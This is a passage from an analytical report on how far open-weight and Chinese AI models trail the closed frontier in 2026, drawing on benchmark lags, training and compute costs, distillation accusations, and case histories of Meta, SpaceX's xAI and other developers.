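| Epoch AI, China and the US | Best models from 2023 to December 2025 | Scores within one point | 7 months | Too long for 2026, since it includes the large early gap |
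| Barry, cyber | GLM-5.3 and earlier closed models, October 2026 | Same score on the cyber index | 6–7 months | Perhaps too short, since developers restrict their best hacking models |
| Mozilla, task length | Open and closed models on METR's tasks | Same task length on a fitted trend | 4.4 months | Uncertain, since METR has tested few open models |

The four-month figure depends on a generous rule. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores, and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI adds that the true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are secret and because closed developers do not always release their strongest models.

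The four-month figure for open models and the seven-month figure for China involve mostly the same followers, because the leading Chinese models are nearly all open. The difference therefore doesn't show that China is three months further behind than open models in general. The Chinese average is longer partly because of the stricter rule and partly because it includes the 14 months before a Chinese model overtook GPT-4 in May 2024. The smallest gap in the period averaged was four months.

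Mozilla calls its calculation a "simplified reproduction" of METR's work. It finds that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. For open models, the length doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but the open trend is based on little data. Earlier in 2026, a reader of the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* pointed out that the last Chinese model METR had tested was a version of Kimi K2 from November 2025. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, though its result is close to Epoch AI's.

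Other tests of hacking ability support a lag of roughly half a year. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports an estimate of 5.7 months by the research group Lyptus. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second result less because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model failed for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

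Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in stressing the danger, reports a slightly shorter lag. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, five months after Claude Mythos Preview first did so. An Epoch AI experiment independently supports the claim about GLM-5.3's ability, though not the exact date. In it, GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

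### How the choice of test changes the lag

Measurements of a single model's lag can differ, as they did for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and its hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

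The measured lag depends most on whether a benchmark's questions are secret. *How far behind are open models* draws on 17 benchmarks and sets a series of score thresholds on each, usually five percentage points apart. It measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. The current lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers of open models may have trained on the public questions or tuned their models to do well on that kind of test.

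However, the private figure could be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests. The post nevertheless speculates that the lag in real work is larger still, because the big closed developers learn more from business customers.

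In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object to following any fixed set of benchmarks over several years, because each benchmark belongs to the period it was designed for. They instead divide the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different tests for each. They find that the gap moves in cycles. A leader opens each era with a new kind of model, and the others then work out how it was done. With each new era, the time open models took to match the first closed model of that era halved.

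The objection is sound for old tests but weaker for the ECI, which adds harder benchmarks as models improve, although a single scale can still hide a follower's weakness in a new kind of work. SemiAnalysis's solution relies on very little data. Its three eras give only two halvings, and the firm chose the tests partly by "personal taste".

### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of major open releases on a single index designed for comparisons over time. The lag is the time between the day a public closed model reached the open model's score and the day the open model's weights were released.

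| Open model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

DeepSeek-R1 made the idea of a fast Chinese follower famous by reproducing the step-by-step reasoning of OpenAI's o1-preview 130 days after its release. Few people did valuable work with R1, according to Cloutier and colleagues, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

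Chinese models moved closer to the American frontier in the summer of 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that they trailed American models by 6% on leading benchmarks in June, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Kimi K3 came out in July and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of website coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a six- to twelve-month lead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for at least another six months, according to *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026).

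K3 had not erased the lead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 noted that K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5 and seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol, but doubted that the benchmarks showed parity. On Raschka's broader index, K3 only matched closed models from 95 days earlier. Mozilla records that Fable 5 beat K3 by 92 rating points on professional knowledge work, which is equivalent to winning about 63% of comparisons.

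Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company said it had kept GLM-5.2's base model and that every gain came from post-training, so it did not have to pay for another pre-training run.

### Signs of a widening gap

In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the recent trend on Artificial Analysis's main index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not take the forecast very seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on Artificial Analysis's other index.

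The 93-day lag is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind a month earlier. The lag grew because no better open model appeared in that month. The score gap between it and the best closed model grew faster. On Raschka's index, the highest score by a closed model rose 31 points, from about 337 on 1 September to 368 by early December, after rising by at most 14 in the previous twelve weeks. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, also scored higher on the ECI than expected from the recent trend.

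Followers have also become less competitive on price. In *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), the data company Village identified the most capable model a customer could buy at each of 201 budgets. An open model was the best choice at 41% of them in June and at 3% in October, the lowest share since the series began in 2024. That share is 16% if Village includes more of the very lowest and highest budgets. Earlier peaks in the open share also faded within a quarter, so one strong open release could reverse the result.

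Longer-term comparisons disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI's latest figure for the lag in cyber capabilities is shorter than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's average lag for open models rose from three months in the period up to October 2025 to four in 2026, and *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag has grown since DeepSeek-R1. The latest data show that the leaders' capability advantage has grown since September, but it is still unknown whether followers will now take longer to reach a given level.

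### What DeepSeek's $6 million leaves out

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model had cost less than $6 million. The figure is believable for what it covers. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip and $2 a chip-hour, the run would cost about $4.6 million.

DeepSeek's reported cost for V3 covers only the final training run. Its report says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also leaves out salaries and the later training that turned V3 into R1. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, nevertheless treats it as the cost of R1, compares it with Amodei's forecast of $5 billion to $10 billion for a frontier run in 2025 or 2026, and concludes that DeepSeek did the job for a thousandth of the price. A fairer comparison is with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out six months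 before V3. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for that model is 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $38 million at the same prices. DeepSeek's run was about eight times cheaper, which is still impressive.

By the same arithmetic, Z.ai's GLM-4.5, released in August 2025, cost about $6 million to train. The company's accounts show that it spent $183 million on compute for research and development in the first half of that year, about thirty times as much.

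### What Chinese developers spend

Z.ai and its rival MiniMax had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI compares those accounts with press reports of Anthropic's finances.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
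| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and other expenses | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

These companies are small by frontier standards, but their budgets are far larger than a university or an ordinary start-up could raise. They also depend on investors even more than Anthropic did. MiniMax spent six times its revenue and Z.ai nearly twelve times, while Anthropic spent about twice its revenue. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

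The stock market valued Z.ai at over $127 billion at times in 2026, after a year in which the company sold $106 million of products. But its shares fell 40% in two days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3, so followers face competition from each other as well as from the leaders. Some model prices are also rising. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices between 2.3- and 4.6-fold in August.

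Other Chinese followers belong to large technology groups. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, invested 126 billion yuan (about €15 billion) in the year to March 2026, mostly in cloud computing and data centres, according to BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026). Tencent invested 53 billion yuan in the second quarter. Much of that capacity serves ordinary cloud customers. BOFIT cites a Rhodium Group estimate that American companies still outspent Chinese ones on data centres about tenfold in 2025.

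### Checking the lag against falling costs

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, a follower *L* months behind needs 6^(*L*/12) times less compute than the leader. A four-month lag reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.8, and a seven-month lag by a factor of 2.8. A follower that used even less compute must have had some other help. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute allow a check of two cases.

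| Follower and the model it roughly matched | Time between releases | Saving expected from better methods | Estimated saving | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 189 days | 2.5 times | 8 times | 3.2 times |
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 | 173 days | 2.3 times | 11 times | 4.9 times |

Methods would have to improve about 170-fold a year to explain the second case on their own. The estimate of the unexplained savings is rough, because the compute figures for both American models are speculative and the scores do not match exactly. V3 scored three points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI, while Kimi K2.5 scored nearly two points lower than GPT-5. Even so, both followers seem to have saved several times more compute than the lag alone would allow.

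Comparing annual budgets leaves a smaller gap to explain. If Z.ai and MiniMax kept up their pace of spending through 2025, Anthropic spent 11 times as much on research compute as Z.ai and 22 times as much as MiniMax. But a follower seven months behind is matching what the leader could do on an earlier, smaller budget. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. Together with the sixfold gain, this growth lets a follower spend 6.4 times less than the leader in the same year. This leaves an unexplained gap of 1.8 times for Z.ai and 3.4 times for MiniMax.

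### How followers make up the difference

A follower already knows what is possible. OpenAI had to find out whether training a model to reason at length would work, but DeepSeek could start out knowing that it did. Published methods also save followers experiments. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Grogan points out that anyone can read about both techniques. Staff who move between companies bring knowledge of what failed, which rarely appears in papers.

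These advantages mostly reduce the cost of research. Renting chips lowers the up-front cost but doesn't reduce the number of operations in a training run. Distillation does reduce that number, because the student model's total leaves out the teacher's compute. Tuning for public benchmarks can also make a cheaply trained model look more capable than it is.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a November 2026 Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. An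 American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Neither side has published a figure. If distillation explained the whole remainder for Kimi K2.5, a model trained on so little compute would have matched GPT-5 after 16 months without it, instead of under six. On these estimates, that is the most distillation could explain, and better data and benchmark tuning must account for some of the remainder.

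In at least one case, release dates cast doubt on an accusation of distillation. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Its developer, Z.ai, did not respond to a request for comment. When GLM-5.2 came out, GPT-5.5 had been available for about eight weeks, but Opus 4.8 had been available for less than three, which left very little time to collect its answers, train on them and test the result. Anthropic released its small Haiku 5.5 model two weeks after Opus 5.5, and Village thinks closed developers distil their cheap models from their larger ones, but Anthropic could use Opus 5.5 before anyone else.

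GLM-5.3 is harder to explain by copying. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so Z.ai is unlikely to have had many of its answers to train on, yet GLM-5.3 showed the same kind of hacking ability within months. It may have learned from other models, since AISI saw a similar jump in GPT-5.5, which went on general sale in April. Restricting one model does little to slow followers if a rival sells one that is nearly as good.

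## Case histories: whether money alone buys frontier capability

Fast followers get within months of the frontier on a fraction of a leader's budget. Organisations that can match the leaders' budgets provide a more direct test of whether money is enough. If one of them has tried to reach the frontier and failed, money is not sufficient, and there may be fewer frontier developers than budgets alone would suggest. There may be more than budgets suggest if someone has reached the frontier with little money, since that would show money is not necessary. Meta is the most useful case for testing whether money is sufficient because, after failing, it spent far more and tried again.

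### Meta's failure and recovery

Meta's Llama 3 models were the best open-weight models when they came out, according to SemiAnalysis (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026, *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*). Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a failure. Meta later admitted using special, unreleased versions of the model to raise some of its published benchmark scores (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Critics also alleged that benchmark answers had got into the training data (*Life After Llama*).

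Lack of money does not explain Llama 4's failure. Meta's capital spending was about $72 billion in 2025, judging by the growth rate Forlini (2026) gives in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*. Meta has since said that its new methods can match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute. If that is right, Llama 4 fell short because of how Meta used its chips, not because it had too few.

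In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, head of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Kan and colleagues regard the investment as a way to hire Wang and the best of Scale's safety and evaluation staff. Meta also spent more than $1 billion buying out the venture fund of investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By the end of June it had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers from rivals, most of them from OpenAI. Some pay packages were worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

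The unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. It took fourth place on Artificial Analysis's main index, one point behind Claude Opus 4.6 and five behind the leaders. It was weaker at coding, where it scored 47 against GPT-5.4's 57. Kan and colleagues judge it more harshly, saying it trailed two open-weight Chinese models of about the same date on most benchmarks. Meta had deliberately made the model small to check its new methods before using them on larger models.

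Three more versions followed within five months. In September Muse Spark 1.3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Only Meta's partners could use the version that earned that score. On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full. Both had larger base models, and Meta trained them at Prometheus, its new gigawatt-scale data centre. The overhaul had begun fourteen months earlier, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026).

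| Date | Model | Meta's capital spending | Result on Artificial Analysis's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | About $72 billion in 2025 | None comparable |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | $31 billion in April–June | Fourth, with 52 against the leaders' 57 |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | $34.9 billion in July–September | Third, with 62 |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | $135–145 billion expected for 2026 | Joint second, with 56 against 58 |
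| 27 October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full, on the revised index | As above | At most 50, against 58 |

The 2026 spending figures come from Gerut (2026), *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Artificial Analysis revised its index during the year, so the ranks and the gaps to the leader are more informative than the scores.

### How close Muse Wonder came

Wang told Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, that the new models were "true frontier models", but Fried cautioned that independent tests had not yet confirmed Meta's scores. The first independent tests largely confirmed them. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reported that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Muse Wonder Full on the index, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was three points behind Meta's model. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes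 up the frontiers, open and closed*, and LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026) also put only Opus 5.5 clearly ahead. Another testing firm, Vals, ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks.

Meta's results looked weaker two weeks later, when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its index that gives 60% of the weight to tests with secret questions or answers. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50, so Muse Wonder Full can have scored at most 50. The standard Muse Wonder scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), two points below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

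Given what happened with Llama 4, Meta may have tuned its models to public tests. The revision also replaced several tests with harder ones in science and coding, so Meta may instead be weaker in those subjects. Muse Wonder Full still led one of the nine tests in the new index. Price is a clearer weakness. Muse Wonder cost $6.95 per task on the index, more than five times as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 11 points higher.

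By October 2026, Meta was close to the two leading developers but probably still behind them. It had returned to the frontier, about sixteen months after the Scale deal, only under a looser definition that doesn't require matching the leaders.

### Whether Meta's money failed or worked slowly

The evidence that money failed Meta is strongest for the first year after Llama 4. Meta had chips, cash and an experienced research group before that model failed, and a year later some cheaper Chinese models could beat its best one. Even in October its best models trailed those of Anthropic, which had started 2026 with a similar amount of compute and far less money of its own.

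The other reading is that frontier models take time to develop, so a verdict in April 2026 was premature. Kan and colleagues argued in July that Meta's rate of improvement mattered more than its current position. They did not expect Meta to match Anthropic or OpenAI before the end of the year, but thought it could pass Google by then. Muse Wonder came out before the end of the year and did about as well as Google's best model in the first tests.

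The second reading fits the whole record better. Meta already had the money in 2025, but it did little good until the company replaced the people in charge, rebuilt its methods and changed how it collected data. However, those changes were extremely expensive, and an organisation with good judgement but without a fortune could not have hired the same people or given them a gigawatt of computing power.

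Money also allowed Meta to try again after Llama 4 failed. Its capital spending was $85 billion in three of the five quarters from July 2025 to September 2026, although much of the capacity this bought is used for advertising and selecting posts. In the last of those quarters, its operations and investments used $2.1 billion more cash than they brought in. Investors tolerated this because the advertising business was growing, with revenue up 26% in a year. A start-up whose main model had failed as badly would probably have struggled to raise money for another.

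### SpaceX rents out what it cannot use as well

Elon Musk's company xAI shows that a developer can buy its way to the frontier and then fall behind. It built its first large data centre, Colossus, in 122 days. In February 2026 it merged with SpaceX, whose AI unit has since been called SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI.

In November the New York Times reported that Musk had told staff the company was behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it could earn more by renting out its computing power than by using all of it for its own models. According to IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), which summarises the report, Musk briefly renamed a staff group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". Some engineers had to justify their chip use every week.

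The rentals have grown since Anthropic first agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month. The bill will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the promised capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The contracts run to 2029 and could be worth $120.5 billion in total, though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial period that ends in early 2027. Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, calls SpaceX's position paradoxical because it makes its money by strengthening the companies it wants to beat.

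*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the trouble was partly technical, since Colossus 1 contained several generations of Nvidia chips and SpaceX had difficulty connecting it to two other sites more than ten miles away. Delays matter because chips working on one training run must constantly exchange results, and the fastest wait for the slowest. Meta faced a similar problem at Prometheus, which consists of 27 data centres on six campuses, one of them at least 75 kilometres from the rest. It built a special network and designed its training around the delays. Pre-training can stay within one region, while reinforcement learning can run at distant sites without synchronising them. Both companies could afford the chips, but only Meta seems to have got distant sites to work together for training.

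The loss of staff may have hurt SpaceX more. Eight of xAI's co-founders had left by mid-May 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026). The pre-training team had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five in a year, and its coding-model project had gone through at least four leaders in a few months. Somebody also deleted important training data by mistake. According to the same report, xAI spent months trying to train a coding model on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, so developers with plenty of chips can turn to distillation too.

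SpaceX has not given up. In November it announced plans to spend $74 billion on data centres in Arizona and Texas, and Musk has described the rental to Anthropic as short-term. If SpaceX rebuilds its research team, it could take capacity back and try again, as Meta did. For now it is the clearest example of a well-funded developer that reached the frontier and could not stay there.

### Compute and rank in 2026

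Anthropic, by contrast, took the lead with less compute than its main rival, OpenAI. It spent about half as much as OpenAI on research compute in 2025.

By July 2026 Anthropic's models were at the top of Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, followed by OpenAI's. The table compares Epoch AI's median estimates of each developer's compute at the end of 2025 with that developer's best model on the index at two later dates.

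| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | April 2026 | Late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Joint first (57) | Second (57) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Joint first (57) | Third (50) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Third (53) | First (58) |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Fourth (52) | At most 50 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Outside the top four | No model in the top five |

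In April the ranking followed compute almost exactly. By October it no longer did, because Anthropic had passed two developers with larger fleets and Google had fallen well behind both leaders. Both results are weak evidence. Epoch AI's ranges for the top four overlap, the October models benefited from chips that arrived during 2026, and a ranking of five developers can match almost anything by chance. Success also helps developers get more compute. Anthropic could sign enormous contracts in 2026 because customers were already paying for its models.

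The table shows that a developer can have nearly 50% more compute than a rival, as OpenAI did compared with Anthropic, without ranking ahead of it. It doesn't show what effect a fiftyfold difference would have, because every developer in it was spending billions.

Before the SpaceX deal, Anthropic's smaller fleet left it so short of capacity that subscribers used up their allowances faster at busy hours (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). The shortage limited the number of customers Anthropic could serve more visibly than it limited the quality of its models. A developer in that position can rent chips if someone with spare ones is willing to supply a competitor.

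Anthropic also bought part of its advantage. It spent less on chips than OpenAI, but competing was still expensive. Kan and colleagues report that no other developer has been as aggressive in buying coding tasks for reinforcement learning from the start-ups that produce them, and they consider this an important reason why Anthropic's models program so well.

### Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Reflection

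Microsoft had money, data centres, most of Inflection's staff and access to OpenAI's technology, yet no Microsoft model was among the top six in October. Kan and colleagues say it wasted an early lead in coding tools and made poor use of what it could take from OpenAI. Microsoft's case is weaker evidence than Meta's that money alone is not enough, because Microsoft could sell OpenAI's models and so had less reason to build its own.

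Amazon is one of Anthropic's main suppliers of compute, so it profits when Anthropic does well. Its own open-weight model, Ergo, was further behind the closed frontier at release than DeepSeek-R1 had been, although Amazon could outspend DeepSeek many times over. However, a company's open release may not be its best model, and Amazon may never have committed to leading. Kan and colleagues think Meta is the only large cloud or internet company that has put all its available resources into reaching the frontier.

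Mistral, a French developer, has tried for longer with less money. Its Mistral Large 4 got 38 on the index in mid-October, when the best model scored 58. Reflection AI, the start-up that rents $150 million of capacity a month from SpaceX, announced its first model, Beam, in the same week. Meta immediately released the weights of a stronger model, Muse Spark Open. Lambert observes that all three were competing with Chinese models already months old.

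Reflection is therefore not at the frontier, but one model is too little evidence to judge the company. Meta's new unit also started with a model that trailed the leaders, and it took six more months to get close.

### Developers that stopped

Some well-funded start-ups have given up training frontier models. Inflection had raised more than a billion dollars before most of its staff went to Microsoft in March 2024, and the remaining company turned to building customised models for businesses. Adept's founders and much of its team joined Amazon three months later. Adept said that developing general models alongside its main product, software agents for office work, would have required it to devote too much attention to fundraising. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese start-up 01.AI, said in January 2025 that the company would concentrate on smaller, cheaper models and leave the largest ones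 to big companies that could afford them.

The reasons Adept and 01.AI gave support the claim about rising costs. But a company that drops out has an incentive to blame money, which is less embarrassing than weak research or a product that few people wanted. Inflection could have paid for GPT-4's training run many times over, but it could not count on investors to fund a series of ever larger runs with little revenue in between.

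Rising costs may also have made these companies worth more for their staff than as competitors. A large firm that needed researchers could offer them pay and chips that no start-up could match. The companies' exits reduced the number of independent developers, even though most of their staff kept working in AI.

### Reaching the frontier with little money

No developer has clearly reached the frontier without a very large budget. Anthropic and xAI both spent billions of dollars to get there. Chinese companies have come closest on smaller budgets, though they usually match frontier capabilities months later.

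Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best candidate. In late October it was 12 points behind the leader on the revised index, but it beat every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's two coding tests. Kan and colleagues wrote in July that Chinese developers were too short of compute to truly reach the frontier. Moonshot has now reached it in one kind of work, which is more than they allowed for, but it remains far behind in science. The index measures only finished models, so it can't be used to work out how much Moonshot saved by following others.

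The absence of low-budget developers at the frontier is weaker evidence than it seems that getting there takes a lot of money, because a small team that seemed likely to succeed would soon receive billions from investors or an offer from a larger company. It would then no longer be poor by the time it reached the frontier. At times in 2026, for example, stock market investors valued Z.ai at more than a thousand times its previous year's sales.

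### Talent, data, organisation and time

A similar selection problem affects the rich developers, because funding isn't assigned at random. Investors choose teams they already believe in, which makes money look more effective than it is. Meta spent most heavily after it had fallen behind, which has the opposite effect. Five or ten cases are too few to separate these two biases.

The cases give a rough idea of how long entry takes. xAI reached the top three 17 months after its founding, and Meta took 16 months to get from the Scale deal to Muse Wonder. Both hired experienced people and could build data centres quickly. A government or company starting today with the same resources would probably need well over a year, and the frontier would advance in that time.

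Data is the easiest of the other ingredients to buy. According to Kan and colleagues, frontier developers pay $5,000 or more for one good coding task, which takes a skilled engineer about a week to make. In May 2026 Meta assigned about 3,000 of its own engineers to this work. At that rate they would make around 150,000 tasks a year, worth about $750 million at $5,000 each. Meta has also recorded its employees' screens to collect examples of real office work. A small developer could buy some of the same material, but it does not have tens of thousands of employees to record.

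The supply of talent is harder to increase. Meta's recruits came largely from OpenAI, but also from Anthropic, Google and Thinking Machines, a start-up that lost a co-founder and at least three early employees to Meta. Each hire that helped Meta catch up therefore weakened a competitor or another possible entrant. If only a few hundred people know how to run frontier training, ten companies cannot all repeat Meta's recovery, even if they can all afford it. Nobody has measured how many such people exist, and the number presumably grows as each developer trains new staff.

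Money seems to buy good organisation less reliably than anything else a developer needs. Meta before its overhaul and SpaceX in 2026 both had more chips than they could use well. Meta still has organisational problems after the overhaul. One of three computing specialists it hired from OpenAI in April had left by July because of the culture in the infrastructure group.

Meta will soon provide a harder test of whether money alone buys frontier capability. Kan and colleagues project that by the end of 2026 it will have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic, and that its training compute will be comparable to theirs through 2027. If Meta's models still trail at the end of 2027, a shortage of money or chips will no longer explain the gap.

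## Open-weight releases by well-funded developers

In October 2026, three days after releasing Muse Wonder, Meta let anyone download the weights of a slightly older model. If rich developers keep doing this, it matters less that few organisations can pay for frontier training, because others can get a good model for free. The size of this effect depends on what people can do with the weights and why developers give them away.

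### What a download includes

Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and the developer cannot raise the price, alter the model or cut off a user. Users can also train the model further on their own data, or study its internal workings, which closed developers do not show their customers. Some build other models from it, as DeepSeek did when it transferred R1's reasoning into smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, held over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by March 2026.

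Well-funded developers release weights without most of what produced them. None of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla examined included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires. Without that information, recipients can improve a finished model but cannot repeat its training on a larger scale. A Swiss public consortium released its model's weights, data and training code, but the model is well short of the frontier.

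| Activity | Do the weights make it possible? | Effect on concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model on one's own terms | Yes | Spreads control, and spreads sales to rival hosting companies |
| Adapting it | Yes | Spreads control, and capability in specialised uses |
| Studying it | Yes | Spreads capability a little, as others learn its methods |
| Building other models from it | Yes | Spreads capability among followers |
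| Training the next generation | No | Frontier capability stays concentrated |
| Obtaining the training data | No | Frontier capability stays concentrated |
| Affording large-scale use | No | Compute stays concentrated, and some sales with it |

### Why a firm gives away an expensive model

A developer has already paid for training by the time it decides whether to release a model's weights. Releasing them mainly costs the developer sales it would otherwise have made, so firms that earn their money from something else lose the least by giving models away.

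Chip makers and cloud companies can gain from free models because they sell the computing needed to run them. Suppose a company spends $3 million a year on AI, of which $1 million pays for computing and $2 million is the model developer's margin. If an equally good free model appears and the company keeps its budget, it can buy three times as much computing. *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (心怡, 2026), a Chinese analysis of competition between developers, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said free AI is good for chips and data centres. But Nvidia gains no matter who releases the free model, so it would rather somebody else paid to train it.

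A free model limits what rivals can charge for a similar one. This suits Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising, far better than it suits OpenAI or Anthropic. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, interprets Meta's recent releases as a way to get its AI onto hardware that other companies control.

Developers can also gain from wide adoption. Luong describes a loop in China in which outside users improve a model and the improvements attract more users. The Chinese state encourages this, and some provinces have offered to halve cloud companies' electricity bills. Luong leaves open whether Chinese developers release weights because they prefer openness or because they have adapted to a shortage of chips. A developer short of chips has a good reason to release weights, since users then supply the computing themselves.

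American companies also appeal to national policy. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay in which he presented American open models as the answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot and asked the US government for support.

None of these motives requires a firm to release its best model, and a firm that also sells models has a strong reason to hold it back.

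### Who gained from the July 2026 letter

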